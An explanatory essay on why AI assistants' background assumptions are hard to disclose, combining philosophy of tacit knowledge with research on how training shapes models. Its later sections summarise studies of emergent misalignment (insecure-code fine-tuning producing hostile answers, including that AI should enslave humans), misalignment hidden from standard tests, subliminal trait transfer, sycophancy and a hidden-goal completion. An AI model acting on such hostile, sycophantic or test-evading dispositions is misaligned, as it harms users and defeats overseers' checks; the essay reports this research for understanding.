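# The limits of disclosing an AI assistant's background assumptions

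## What an assistant's background assumptions are and what disclosing them requires

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to look up facts, write code and get advice about work, health, money and family. Advice depends on facts and on what the adviser thinks matters, believes exists and counts as a good reason, and advisers usually leave much of this unstated.

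An assistant's background assumptions are commitments about values, facts, concepts or good reasoning that shape its answers without appearing in them. A common proposal is to disclose them by telling users, in words they can use, which assumptions the assistant works from. How much disclosure requires depends on where the assumptions come from and what kind they are.

### Where the assumptions enter

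Every assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one small piece after another. The developer trains the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. It picks up grammar, facts and the writers' habits, such as what they mention first when they discuss old age and what they never mention. The pretrained model can continue any text, but it does not behave as an assistant until post-training, when the developer trains it further on example conversations, ratings and rewards. Assumptions enter here too, without anyone writing them down. The people who rate answers typically choose from a limited set of options, as Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) note in *Ontologies in Design*, so they cannot pick a kind of answer that is never in the set.

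Developers also publish specifications, which describe how they intend their models to behave. Examples are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training does not always produce the behaviour developers intend, so it helps to distinguish intended behaviour (what the developer means the model to do) from enacted behaviour (what people observe it doing). When OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026, it conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several causes, including training that lags behind revisions of the text and training that inadvertently teaches behaviour at odds with it.

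The system prompt comes last, after training. It contains instructions that the deployer, the company offering the assistant to the public, places before the conversation, and users usually do not see it. (OpenAI separates system messages, which it writes itself, from developer messages, which come from the businesses that build on its models. "System prompt" here covers both.) In one example OpenAI gives, a shop instructs the model to steer customers towards the shop's own products and not to mention other stores.

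### The care-home question

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since autumn. He wants to stay in his house. She lives two hours away and has a job and two children. She asks whether she should move him into a care home.

An assistant would probably begin by expressing sympathy and telling her that the decision is hers. It would then explain the danger of another fall, recommend a professional assessment of her father's needs, and mention home help and a wearable alarm. Finally, it would urge her to listen to his wishes and remind her to look after herself. Most readers would find little to object to in this answer, but it rests on a stated rule, an unstated weighting and a concept, and each poses a different problem for disclosure.

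Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should not decide for the user. In the 2025 edition, a user asks whether to end a relationship, and the approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". The October 2026 edition restates the principle. The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under that passage, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but may not treat its prediction of what she will choose as a choice she has already made.

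Anyone can look up this rule, but applying it to the care home question means assuming that "you" refers to the person typing, which the rule doesn't specify. The father is not part of the conversation, and a rule that protects the user's autonomy leaves the decision about his home to his daughter.

The weighting is how much safety counts against independence, and how much the daughter's interests count against her father's. It shows in what the answer puts first, how much space each consideration gets and how firmly each suggestion is worded. No published rule sets the weighting, and a rule could hardly cover every such case. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the 2026 edition, that it hopes models will exercise good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, and such judgment always involves some weighting. One assistant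 might start to favour the care home once the yearly chance of a serious fall passes 20 per cent, and another only at 40 per cent. The description "balances safety against independence" fits both, but they would give opposite advice about a father whose risk is 30 per cent.

The concept is the person as a separate individual. The answer treats father and daughter as two people, each with their own interests, whose claims someone must balance. Many families would frame the question differently. If the household is the basic unit, an old man's falls have happened to the household, and the natural question is how its members should rearrange themselves, including who moves in with whom and which brother or sister takes the nights. A reminder to "look after yourself" makes less sense there. The individualist answer doesn't mention this view, so it contains no argument against it.

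Haghighi and her colleagues work at this level. They separate questions of value (who gets fair treatment, whose identity goes missing) from questions of ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists. Their example of a therapy chatbot is close to the care-home case. Checking its values may show that it ignores certain groups of patients, while checking its ontology may show that it never treats healing as something a community does together. They find that most critical research on language models concerns values, so ontological assumptions have had less attention.

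The researchers also put 14 questions to four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard). *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), an account of the study from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that every definition the chatbots gave in reply to "What is a human?" described a biological individual, even when the reply acknowledged that cultures disagree. Bard described humans as "interconnected beings" only after the researchers asked it to consider non-Western philosophies. Those systems are now several generations old, and the researchers call their analysis provisional. The study illustrates this type of assumption but is weak evidence of how common it is in current assistants.

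In a smaller exercise from the same study, Nava Haghighi, the lead author, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk and branches without roots. When she said that she was from Iran, the decoration and setting changed, but the roots were still missing. They appeared once she wrote that everything in the world is connected. She could get a tree with roots because she already had one in mind. A user who has never thought of the household as the unit of decision has no reason to ask for an answer that starts from it.

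### What a disclosure has to get through

For the daughter to benefit from a disclosure, six things have to happen.

1. Someone notices the assumption. This is easy for a written rule. For the concept of the separate person it may take someone who grew up with a different one.
2. Someone puts it into words. "The assistant values safety" is too vague to help. "After a second fall, the assistant tends to recommend residential care even when the parent objects" would give the daughter something to work with.
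3. Someone checks that the assumption drives behaviour. A sentence can sound right and be false of the model. One check is to vary the father's wishes while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the advice moves. A self-report, meaning the model's own statement about its values, tendencies or reasons, does not settle the matter. An audit might: this is a systematic test of a model's behaviour or internal workings that does not take its self-description on trust.
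4. Someone selects it as important. The answer also assumes that falls hurt, that money is limited and that the daughter is telling the truth. A list of everything would be useless, so somebody has to judge which assumptions would change a user's decision, and that judgement has assumptions of its own.
5. Someone delivers it. A paragraph in a long document on a developer's website is public, but the daughter, writing late in the evening after a call from the hospital, will probably never see it.
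6. The user understands it and can act on it. She has to connect a general statement to her father's case. She also needs something to do about it, such as asking again from a different starting point or talking to someone who sees families differently.

Different parties are responsible for different steps. A developer can word a rule but may have trouble noticing a concept that its whole staff shares. Outside auditors can check behaviour, but they have no way to show users a notice. Losses also compound across the steps. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others (an invented figure), only about a quarter of disclosures would reach a user who could use them.

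Some assumptions are easy to disclose. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may draw on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. The assumption came from the user, takes one line to state and is relevant to her answer, and she can change it with a short reply. The household concept has none of these advantages, and the weighting of safety has few. An assistant could become very good at disclosing assumptions like those in the job-offer example while its deeper assumptions remained undisclosed.

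### Why people want disclosure

The first reason is respect for the person taking the advice. The daughter is about to make a serious decision about someone else's life, so she has a fair claim to know what the advice rests on. Developers accept at least part of this. The 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts selective emphasis as a way of steering. An unstated weighting can have the same effect even without an agenda. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that, under the current edition, the model should also not use what it remembers about a user to tilt its answers without her knowledge. For example, a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court ruling should hear both sides' arguments unless she has explicitly asked for a partisan view.

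Disclosure also lets people discount advice, as buyers do when they listen to an estate agent and allow for the commission. If the daughter knew that the assistant leaned towards safety, she could give her father's wishes more weight than they got in the answer. To do that, she needs to know which way the assistant leans and roughly how far. She learns neither from a notice that the assistant "may reflect certain values", so she can only trust all its advice a little less, including the advice that is right.

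Disclosure also allows public scrutiny. OpenAI describes its systems as interacting with hundreds of millions of users, and at that scale a slight tilt towards care homes works much like a social policy, though no single family could detect it. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for publishing its specification. It says that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does before they can contest it. This is the strongest argument for disclosure because it does not require the daughter to read anything. A few researchers, journalists or regulators who understand the disclosure can argue about it on everyone's behalf.

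### "Cannot say" and "will not say"

Developers and deployers knowingly withhold some information from users. OpenAI's models can write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, but users see at most a summary. OpenAI says it withholds the full text because of competition and because the text may include content that breaks the company's own rules. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also keeps the wording of system and developer messages private by default. It compares them to a training manual that a customer-service agent uses without showing it to customers. A detailed policy on dangerous information can itself contain dangerous information, and that reason for withholding it is hard to dispute.

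If hidden instructions materially change an answer, the model must not apply them in a way that misleads the user, unless the deployer has marked them confidential. Deployers can also replace a default that the specification states openly. In one example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the change.

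All of this falls under "will not say". Someone has the words and could release them if a law, a contract or a change of company policy required or allowed it. Whether the reasons for withholding them are good depends on the interests and risks involved, so the answer can differ from case to case.

"Cannot say" covers assumptions that nobody is in a position to state. OpenAI admits something similar when it explains that many people contribute to its specification because nobody "can fit the full set of behaviors", the training process and the consequences in their head. Good tests can remove some of this ignorance, since a large team can know what no individual does. A developer that could run a test and chooses not to is closer to "will not". The ignorance that remains after testing is a limit in principle, and philosophers have argued that some will always remain.

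The care-home case can involve both an explicit instruction and an assumption that nobody chose. If a chain of care homes has instructed the assistant to favour residential care, publishing that one sentence would tell the daughter what she needs to know. But there is no such sentence to publish about the household, because nobody decided that the assistant should think of her father as a separate person.

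## Why some assumptions resist being put into words

Long before AI assistants existed, several philosophers concluded that nobody could state everything they take for granted. Their arguments concern reasoners in general, so they apply to a developer describing its model, a model describing itself, and a daughter describing how her family makes decisions. Each argument supports a limit on what can be stated, but a narrower one than people often infer.

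### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began *The Tacit Dimension* with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020), a philosophy blog post, observes that the exact meaning of this claim is hard to state because it depends on what counts as telling.

Polanyi's favourite examples of knowledge that is hard to put into words are faces and skills. Most people can pick out an acquaintance from a huge crowd but cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes how the British police assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and notes that the finished picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi argues that we attend to the face while relying on its features, which we know only through what they contribute to the whole. Attending to the parts can even destroy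 the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and cannot play.

Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. An adviser who leans towards care homes without knowing why would be in a similar position. But the experimenters knew which syllables preceded the shocks, since they had chosen them. Polanyi concedes that people can readily observe such particulars once someone has identified them, and that in a related experiment some subjects avoided the shocks consciously.

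In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the rule by which a cyclist stays upright. When the bicycle tilts by an angle *a* at speed *v*, the rider must turn towards the tilt along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Polanyi infers that explicit knowledge always depends on someone who understands and applies it, and that this understanding is tacit. He therefore concludes that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

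That is a good argument against replacing a skill with a text, but disclosure aims for less. A passenger can learn that a driver brakes late without being able to drive. Similarly, the daughter who asks about a care home can learn which way the assistant leans without acquiring its ability to weigh considerations. Polanyi's argument does apply to the daughter herself. She still has to judge how a general sentence about the assistant applies to her father, and more sentences cannot fully replace that judgment.

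### Sentences and their Background

The American philosopher John Searle found a similar limit in language. In *Literal meaning* (1978, online 2012), he argues that a sentence does not always have a literal meaning independent of context. For example, if a cat and a mat are floating in outer space, touching each other, it is unclear whether "The cat is on the mat" is true, because nothing there counts as up or down. The sentence's meaning depends on an assumption about gravity that none of its words express. Someone could add a clause about gravity, but that clause would rest on further assumptions, and Searle sees no point at which the additions would be complete.

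In later work, Searle called what underlies our beliefs the Background and held that it consists of capacities. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes these as skills that cannot be reduced to rules and do not function as representations. It adds that fewer philosophers accept this view than accept Searle's related claim that a belief has content only within a large network of other beliefs.

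The dispute affects what can be disclosed. If the Background is made of unnoticed beliefs, someone could in principle state any one of them, but if it is made of capacities, they could only describe it from outside, as Polanyi's formula describes the cyclist. That description may still be all the daughter needs. Searle's example also suggests that we can find such assumptions by imagining cases where they don't hold, as he did with gravity.

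His argument applies to disclosures too, since they are made of sentences. A notice that an assistant "favours safety" works only if the reader takes "safety" to mean protection from falls. A reader whose first worry is loneliness, or strangers in the house, could understand every word and still misjudge what the advice favours.

### Commitments that inquiry rests on

In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses claims that people neither doubt nor check while they check other things. A historian may question a story about Napoleon without asking whether every record of Napoleon is a forgery. Wittgenstein compares such commitments to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. He adds that people do not learn them explicitly but can discover them later.

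One of Wittgenstein's examples shows that people can state, and later abandon, a "hinge", meaning a commitment that holds an inquiry in place. Around 1950 he treated it as certain, within the system of beliefs he shared with his readers, that nobody had ever been on the moon. He wrote this assumption down and imagined people who thought otherwise. *On Certainty*, which contains the example, was published in 1969, the year people first landed on the moon. Other hinges, such as a person's certainty that she has two hands, are far harder to give up, and some readers of Wittgenstein think that the deepest ones are ways of acting that no sentence captures.

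R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and historian, gave a more exact account in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). In his view, every statement answers a question and every question presupposes something. "The father's balance is poor" answers the question of why he fell, and anyone who asks how to improve his balance presupposes it. Collingwood calls this a relative presupposition. An absolute presupposition underlies questions but never answers one. His example is a doctor who looks for the cause of a disease and loses patience when asked how he knows that everything has a cause.

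Collingwood thought that absolute presuppositions were neither true nor false, because only answers to questions can be true or false. It would follow that nobody can prove them. But he thought people could identify them, and he made this the task of metaphysics, which he redefined as a kind of history. He wrote, for instance, that Newton's physics presupposed that some events have causes, that Kant's presupposed that all do, and that the physics of his own day had dropped the idea of causes. A developer could likewise report that its assistant treats relatives as separate individuals, and would not have to prove that they are.

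### The Tortoise's notebook

The last argument concerns reasoning itself. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the *Alice* books, published it in 1895 as a comic dialogue. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, starts from a short piece of geometry:

- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
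- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles offers a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it down. He points out that getting from A, B and C to Z requires another premise, D, and after D comes E. When the narrator returns some months later, the two have reached about a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

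Achilles turns the step from premises to conclusion into another premise, so he still has to take that step. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise to justify it. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something". He extended this point to human activities generally, which he thought no set of explicit precepts could sum up.

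A specification has the same limit as the rules in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles." However many rules a developer publishes, the model still has to apply them, and a rule about how to apply them would itself have to be applied. Any single rule can still be stated easily, as when Achilles writes down in plain English each one the Tortoise asks for.

### Complete disclosure and useful disclosure

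All these arguments support the claim that, however much someone states, something remains unstated. It is easy to slide from there to the claim that there is something nobody can ever state, but that does not follow. A hospital ward always has a nurse on duty, and this does not mean that some nurse never goes home. In logical notation, with *t* for an occasion on which someone states assumptions and *a* for an assumption, the arguments support:

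∀*t* ∃*a* (*a* remains unstated on *t*)

They do not establish:

∃*a* ∀*t* (*a* remains unstated on *t*)

Searle's capacities come closest to something that can't be put into words, because describing a capacity is different from expressing a belief. But showing that a particular assumption of an assistant can't be described would require an argument about that assumption, and none of these philosophers offers one.

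The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory around stating commitments piece by piece. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he accepts that written rules depend on unwritten practices of applying them, which is consistent with the Tortoise's argument. But he thinks logical words let people state commitments they had previously only acted on. Someone who hears that a wire is copper and concludes that it will conduct electricity is treating that inference as good. The word "if" lets her state the inference as a claim, "If the wire is copper, it conducts," and others can then ask her for reasons.

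Robert Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* (2000) discusses "Boche", an old insult for Germans. People applied it to someone because he was German and concluded that he was cruel, without ever stating the inference. The inference is plainly false when written out as "if he is German, he is cruel". "Vulnerable" could hide a similar inference in the care-home answer. The assistant might apply the word to a man because he is old and has fallen, and then treat it as a reason for others to decide where he lives. If the assistant wrote that inference out, the daughter could reject it.

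Brandom's approach leaves most commitments in place while people examine one of them. But if Searle is right that beliefs get their content from a network, a sentence taken on its own may mean something slightly different to a reader whose network differs. More explanation can address this, but it has to stop at some point.

Stating every assumption behind an answer is therefore impossible. A more useful standard would be to disclose the assumptions that are both contested and consequential. An assumption is contested if some of the people affected by the advice would reject it on reflection, and consequential if replacing it would change the advice. The assumption that falls hurt people is consequential, but hardly anyone disputes it. People may dispute whether to say "care home" or "residential home", but the choice would not change the advice. Treating father and daughter as separate individuals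 meets both conditions, because some families would reject that premise and would get different advice without it.

The standard is hard to apply. Someone can test whether an assumption changes the advice only if they can think of an alternative to it, and can find out whether it is contested only if they know of people who reject it. Neither is likely when the developer's staff and the user share the assumption.

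### Who notices a shared assumption

In their study of trees and chatbots, Haghighi and colleagues made a plain request for a tree, one that mentioned Iran, one about everything being connected, and one in Persian. Changing the language and the nationality produced pictures that the researchers call "eerily similar", with symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk. The images alone are weak evidence that the image generator has a narrow concept of a tree. Most drawings of trees leave out the roots, and an artist who knows all about roots may follow that convention. The generator may also have learned a convention for composing pictures of trees without having a narrow concept of them.

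The written exchanges with the four chatbots are more informative. The researchers interpreted the replies using four "orientations", each with different requirements for an answer.

| Orientation | What it asks | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Does the answer leave room for several ways of grasping reality? | The chatbots considered alternatives to their first answers only when explicitly prompted |
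| Groundedness | Does it describe a way of seeing as particular people live it, or as an abstract type? | Western schools usually appeared under their own names, while others often appeared in bulk as "Indigenous" or "African ontologies" |
| Liveliness | Does it treat ways of seeing as changing over time? | Bard and GPT-4 described their own outlook as evolving, but no answer treated its own assumptions as open to change |
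| Enactment | Does the answer put into practice what it professes? | Some replies listed several perspectives on being human, but the chatbots' other answers used only the biological individual |

The researchers also asked the chatbots whether they could say in which ontology their answers were valid. Bard, Copilot and GPT-3.5 replied that they could. GPT-4 mentioned two obstacles, both of which the researchers accepted: ontologies are often implicit and hard to extract, and explaining them might complicate answers for a general audience.

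In a test of chatbots' definitions of a human, Bard and GPT-3.5 listed Western philosophies in which their definitions would hold. Copilot named "Western ontology" but then repeated an irrelevant passage about arguments for the existence of God. When asked which ontologies would reject the definition, Copilot and GPT-3.5 mentioned Indigenous and other non-Western ones, while Bard offered more Western views, such as transhumanism. Bard and GPT-4 did not acknowledge that their earlier answers had been individualistic until they were asked more questions about non-Western thought.

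As with the roots of the tree, the chatbots mostly produced an alternative when someone who already had it in mind asked for it. Stanford's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* states that current architectures "have no way to surface" the variety in their training data. The replies to the follow-up questions are evidence against that claim, and the paper itself says only that the variety stays relatively hidden. The researchers put each question to each chatbot only once, so a second try might have produced a different answer. The replies also don't show whether a model describes its own frame accurately.

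Haghighi and her colleagues distinguish concepts from values because fixing one may leave the other unchanged. They argue that a developer might make a model's answers sound more collectivist while the system still models people as biological individuals. In the care-home case, however much weight a developer gave the father's wishes, the assistant would still be weighing one person's claims against another's. The distinction is not always this clear, since leaving the roots out of a picture could be a matter of emphasis or of concept.

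Publishing more does not by itself expose a shared assumption. In a second exercise, Haghighi and her colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulation in which 25 characters run on a language model. Its developers had documented their design and released the code, so anyone could read that the system ranks a character's memories by relevance, recency and importance, with breakfast scoring low on importance and a break-up scoring high. Haghighi's team noticed that only waking events get a score, which leaves out dreams and visions that matter a great deal in many traditions. Although the design was public, it took readers with those traditions in mind to notice the omission.

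Other features are invisible in use but easy to measure. Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, uses his title phrase for processes inside language models that neither the model nor its users can inspect. One is the splitting of text into tokens, the small pieces that a model processes. In parallel sentences, he found that Arabic needed 1.6 to nearly 4 times as many tokens as English, depending on the system. A person chatting in Arabic would not see this, but anyone with the software can count the tokens. The count shows a difference in cost and in how much text fits into a conversation, but not what the model assumes about families.

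For assumptions of that kind, Haghighi and her colleagues look to what designers call breakdowns, moments when something people take for granted stops working and they notice it. They warn that staged breakdowns can make other people's views seem exotic, and they prefer to find breakdowns in everyday life. The daughter might have one if she showed the assistant's answer to a neighbour who grew up in a three-generation household, and the neighbour asked why nobody had suggested that her father move in with her.

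## How training produces commitments that nobody chose

An assistant can treat a family as separate individuals even if nobody decided that it should. This can happen because many people shape the assistant, mostly without meeting one another, and each person's work has unintended effects.

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) divides an assistant into layers, from the texts it learns from to the live conversation. At each layer, it separates the standpoint of the people who make that layer, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour that results. Its example of a gap between intention and result is C4, a large collection of web text. C4's makers wanted to filter out harmful content, but the filter also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. A truthful statement of what the makers intended would not have mentioned either loss.

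In shortened form, the grid looks like this:

| Layer | Who shapes it | What they intend | What can result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | People who choose sources, filters and the training objective | A broad collection of text without harmful material | Lost dialects; a model that leans the way its texts lean |
| Post-training | Raters, safety teams, authors of specifications | A helpful assistant that follows stated principles | Flattery, uneven trade-offs between values, departures from the specification |
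| System prompt | Product teams and deployers | An identity, a style and safety limits | Large shifts in opinion, or old leanings that persist beneath the new role |
| Application | Interface designers and experts in the field | Answers that users can read and trust | Users who rely more on confident wording, whether or not it is accurate |
| Conversation | The user | Help with a task, or a stance the user asks for | Drift, persuasion, agreement with whatever the user says |

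Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that statements of intention exist at almost every layer. Accounts of actual behaviour come mostly from outsiders, and deployers rarely describe the combined effect of all the layers beneath their product. A disclosure based on what companies publish would therefore mainly describe their intentions.

### The texts and their filters

The people who wrote the texts in a corpus were arguing on forums, selling mattresses or reporting on council meetings, and very few meant to teach a machine anything. Developers choose which sites to include, which languages to favour, what to filter out and what task to train the model on. Ouyang and colleagues point out, in a passage quoted in *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, that predicting text is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Predicting text also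 doesn't separate facts from assumptions. A model that gets better at predicting what people write about ageing parents learns how common falls are, and also who the writers assume should decide whether a parent moves.

Some groups do choose a viewpoint. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, which are trained on a corpus that the Māori-speaking community governs as its own treasure. Large, general collections of training data also have a viewpoint, but it results from many small decisions about other things.

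*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines documents sampled from six datasets used to train three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data, and 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the two post-training datasets, although the post-training datasets contained less political material (about 2.5% of documents, against 5.4%). The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

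The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions. The stances in a model's training data and in its answers correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 was the only model whose data they could follow through every stage. Its correlation was already above 0.9 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training, so most of the match existed before post-training.

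Ceron and colleagues stress that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Different organisations had collected the pretraining datasets, but the datasets' stances correlated almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen nearly as well as its own. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. To establish a cause, someone would have to train the same model on an altered corpus and see whether its opinions changed. Careful curation changed how strong some stances in the datasets were but not their direction, so a developer can put a lot of work into its data and still end up with a model whose political lean it never discussed.

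### Ratings, rewards and written principles

In post-training, people decide more deliberately what a good answer looks like. The developer writes instructions for raters, who compare answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention that some raters have worked in Kenya for about a dollar an hour. A rater who picks the kinder of two replies to the daughter also endorses everything else in that reply, including its picture of the family, because the rater can't approve them separately. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback disproportionately matched the opinions of liberal, well-off and highly educated people, a result that no single rating could have produced.

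Developers turn such ratings, or the results of automatic tests, into a reward, a number that training adjusts the model to increase. The reward reflects how well an answer did, but not why. If users like answers that agree with them, a model can get a high reward by being right or by being agreeable, and training strengthens whichever habit produced it. Researchers call the second habit sycophancy, and developers who reward user satisfaction may produce it without intending to.

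Murray-Rust and colleagues report that models commonly fall short of their specifications, and OpenAI concedes this about its own models. Gaps and conflicts in the specifications explain part of this, but developers can teach even a clear principle only through a limited number of examples. They want the model to follow it in all the conversations those examples don't cover. How a model extends what it learned to new cases is called generalisation, and it is the main reason models behave differently from what their developers intended.

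### Narrow training, broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a striking example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful or hostile answers to these questions. In the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour beyond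 the training task emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must lie in what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on the particulars of one company's post-training. Other groups trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and found that up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned.

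The datasets were deliberately bad, and another language model judged the answers. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Later work has still found the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training with four model families, including the more recent Qwen3.5, and alignment scores fell in all of them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across questions. They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the effect of that training depended partly on what the model had already learned.

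A common precaution is to mix harmless examples into the training data. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing can hide the problem. After training on mixed data, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 looked well behaved on the standard questions. They gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding, and did so more often when insecure code made up more of the training data. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation could report in good faith that it was not misaligned.

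Harmless data can have odd effects too. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 1870s and the 1880s. This is closer to a background assumption than a wish to enslave humanity is. The model answered a geography question as if it were the nineteenth century, though nobody had told it what year it was.

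### Traits that nobody can see in the data

With insecure code or old bird names, someone who read the training data could at least guess that something was wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe a case in which reading the data would not help. They gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output containing anything but numbers and simple punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no comparable effect.

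The researchers call this subliminal learning, and it also passed on worse traits. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model on insecure code until it was misaligned, had it generate numbers, and removed 34 numbers with grim associations, such as 666. A "student" model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked innocent. A student trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

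The signal does not seem to be a message that any reader could decode. Students that started from a different model than their teacher did not reliably pick up the trait, except with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a result about neural networks in general. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data whatsoever, which changes its weights by Δ_S. The theorem is that

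Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

Imitating a teacher model never moves the student model against the direction the teacher moved. Unless the two changes are exactly at right angles, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher was learning, even if the training data are unrelated to it.

A full training run consists of many steps, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not predict its size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper concentrates on models whose weights are public, because OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. It is therefore uncertain how far the explanation applies to the experiments on OpenAI's models. The question matters because companies routinely train new models on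 the outputs of older ones. If traits can pass between models this way, a developer could publish all its training data, and a careful reader would find only numbers and correct arithmetic, with no sign of the traits.

### One explanation: the assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), proposes a reason why narrow lessons spread. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text written by very different people. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. If the user asked for the flaws, supplying them shows only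 that the Assistant follows instructions, which fits the control experiment by Betley and colleagues. The explanation also fits the bird names, since the people who used them lived in the nineteenth century.

A model can learn a behavior from descriptions of it, without seeing examples. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen Pangolin do so. Developers could use this to teach a specification, but the pretraining corpus also contains a century of stories about AI that no developer wrote. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a half-sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing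 about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that particular goal.

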